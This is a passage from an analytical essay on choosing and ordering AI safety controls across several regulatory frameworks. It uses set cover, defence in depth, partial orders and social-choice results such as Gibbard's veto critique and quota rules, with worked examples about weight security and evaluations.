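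The company could have avoided this mistake by looking for requirements that only one control meets. Only B meets requirement 5 and only C meets requirement 6, so the company needs both, and once it has them it doesn't need A. This check doesn't always solve larger problems. Finding the smallest set of controls is NP-hard, like finding a Kemeny ranking, though ordinary software can usually do it for a few dozen controls. If no control meets more than four requirements, the quick approach never uses more than about 2.1 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) times the minimum number of controls.

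The smallest set may not be the safest. Suppose each control fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. With only B and C, each requirement goes unmet 10% of the time. If the company also keeps A, requirements 1 to 4 each have two controls, and each of those requirements goes unmet 1% of the time. Security engineers add this overlap on purpose and call it *defence in depth*. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* defines the term as a strategy of "variable barriers across multiple layers". The benefit is smaller if one cause, such as a stolen administrator password, can defeat both controls.

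Minimising the number of controls also favours vague ones. A single entry called "manage AI safety" would meet every requirement and be selected over any list of specific controls. Minimising total spending or specialists' time is better, because splitting an entry in two doesn't change the total. Even then, the calculation leaves out any benefit that no framework requires, such as protecting weights against foreign intelligence services. Set cover is therefore useful for removing duplicate documents and meetings, but a company shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards to drop.

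### A full procedure

The pieces form a seven-step procedure. A step is *forced* if facts, logic or law leave only one answer. It is *reasoned* if there are reasons for the answer but competent people could disagree, and *free* if the reasons leave several answers equally acceptable.

| Step | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Match requirements | Merges two requirements only if the match is clearly complete | Reasoned |
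| Intersect duties | Finds the practices that satisfy every duty, using the strictest rule where there is one | Forced, given the matches |
| Resolve conflicts | Applies the legal rules on which duty prevails | Forced where one legal system gives an answer, otherwise reasoned or free |
| Choose controls | Selects controls that meet all the duties, with overlap where failure would be serious | Reasoned; free between equally good sets |
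| Apply dependencies and deadlines | Removes every sequence that can't work or would be late | Forced, apart from estimates of time |
| Keep agreed comparisons | Adds the comparisons that no framework or expert with a veto disputes | Reasoned |
| Judge the rest | Decides the remaining pairs, records why, and tests the result | Reasoned if it survives the test, otherwise free |

The frameworks could all be wrong, so the company needs a reason to rely on the comparisons they agree on. Once it has decided which frameworks to trust, it can see which comparisons remain. If an agreed comparison contradicts a dependency or a deadline, the company drops that comparison and any others that followed only from it.

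This procedure gives the order in which to implement controls. A company that wants to rank them by importance instead has to leave out dependencies and deadlines. The last step does use estimates of importance, but they only need to be precise enough to order the pairs that are still undecided.

Suppose that incident reporting had no deadline after all. Three orders remain, and the company has to decide whether weight security comes before evaluations. Let w be the value of having weight security in place for one week, and e the value of a week of evaluations. Doing evaluations first delays weight security by 4 weeks, at a cost of 4w. Doing weight security first delays evaluations by 20 weeks, at a cost of 20e. Evaluations should therefore come first unless

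4w > 20e, or w > 5e

A company whose experts put w at two to three times e doesn't need to narrow the estimate, because no value in that range changes the order. Weight security is the more important control in that case, but it still comes later because it takes much longer. If the experts' estimates run from three to eight times e, the order isn't robust, and the company can look for better evidence or accept either order. With several uncertain inputs, it could use acceptability analysis instead of a single threshold.

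The calculation assumes that each control brings no benefit until it is finished and a steady benefit afterwards, but weight security rarely works like that. If the team could limit access to the weights in the first two weeks and gain half the benefit, that part would be worth doing before evaluations whenever 4 × w/2 > 2e, or w > e. Splitting the task changes the answer here because it lets the team gain part of the benefit earlier, which splitting an entry on paper does not.

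A useful record would state the comparison, the reason for it, who made it and what finding would reverse it. In this case, the entry might be "evaluations before weight security, because they take a fifth as long; reverse if a week of security is worth more than five weeks of testing". If either order would do, the register should give both controls the same priority and record separately which one the team started first.

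Records also prevent a slow decline in standards. Suppose a company can't rank thorough evaluations against better weight security. It moves money from the evaluations to security, then later moves the money back, but to a cheaper and weaker set of evaluations, which it also can't rank against security. Both moves are permissible, but the company ends up with something clearly worse than it had at the start. It can avoid this by comparing each new plan with the plans it has already given up, as well as with the current one.

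### Does a partial order decide enough?

Gibbard, who proved the theorem on oligarchies, thought that systems of this kind decide far too little. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), written around 1970, he calls a related system of vetoes "vastly unsatisfactory". Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote his explanation that if everybody has a veto, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

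The arithmetic supports him when rankings have little in common. On average, two random rankings agree on half of all pairs, three on a quarter, and ten on one pair in 512. With 42 controls, three random rankings would agree on about 215 of the 861 pairs, and ten on fewer than two. Real frameworks would probably agree much more than that, but each framework a company adds can remove agreed comparisons and never create new ones.

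Missing rankings are an even bigger problem, because the EU Code and ISO/IEC 42001 barely rank their controls by importance. Keeping only the comparisons that every framework makes would leave none, while keeping any that no framework disputes could bring cycles back. For example, one framework might rank only A above B, another only B above C, and a third only C above A. No framework disputes any of these comparisons, but together they form a cycle. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that, under certain conditions, Arrow's result extends to incomplete orders, so incompleteness doesn't automatically avoid the difficulty. The company would need to get complete rankings from a panel of experts or check the combined comparisons for cycles.

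A company could relax the veto slightly. Endriss and Grandi describe *quota rules*, which keep a comparison if enough of the rankings contain it. A high enough quota rules out cycles. A cycle of k controls has k comparisons, and a consistent ranking can contain at most k − 1 of them. If more than (k − 1)/k of the rankings supported each comparison, some ranking would have to contain all k, which is impossible. With ten experts and five controls, the company can therefore keep every comparison that at least nine experts share, plus whatever follows from those comparisons, so one eccentric expert can no longer block everything. But with ten or more controls, ten experts again have to be unanimous, and if the rankings come from frameworks, copies can help a comparison reach the quota.

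Duddy and Piggins prefer to record how much support each comparison has. If two of three rankings put A above B, the comparison gets a value of 2/3 instead of being dropped. The list is still incomplete, but the company can tell a pair with one dissenter from an even split and spend its time on the even splits.

The better answer to Gibbard is that many decisions don't need a complete order. Take the three orders that remained once the policy had to come before evaluations, and suppose every control costs the same.

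| Controls the company can afford | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | Nothing |
| 2 | Policy | Evaluations or weight security |
| 3 | Policy, evaluations | Weight security or incident reporting |
| 4 | All except the audit | Nothing |

If the company can afford one control or four, it knows which to buy even if its experts still disagree about the other comparisons. If it can afford two or three, it has to settle one comparison first. Sen makes the same point about politics. Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery without first having to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like.

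Gibbard's objection still applies when the two controls left unranked are also expensive. If a developer can afford either much stronger security for its model weights or a large programme of biological-weapons tests, but not both, and its experts are evenly divided, a partial order doesn't help and the developer has to make the judgement itself. A weighted score would produce an answer, but if plausible scoring weights point both ways, that answer would depend on who picked them.
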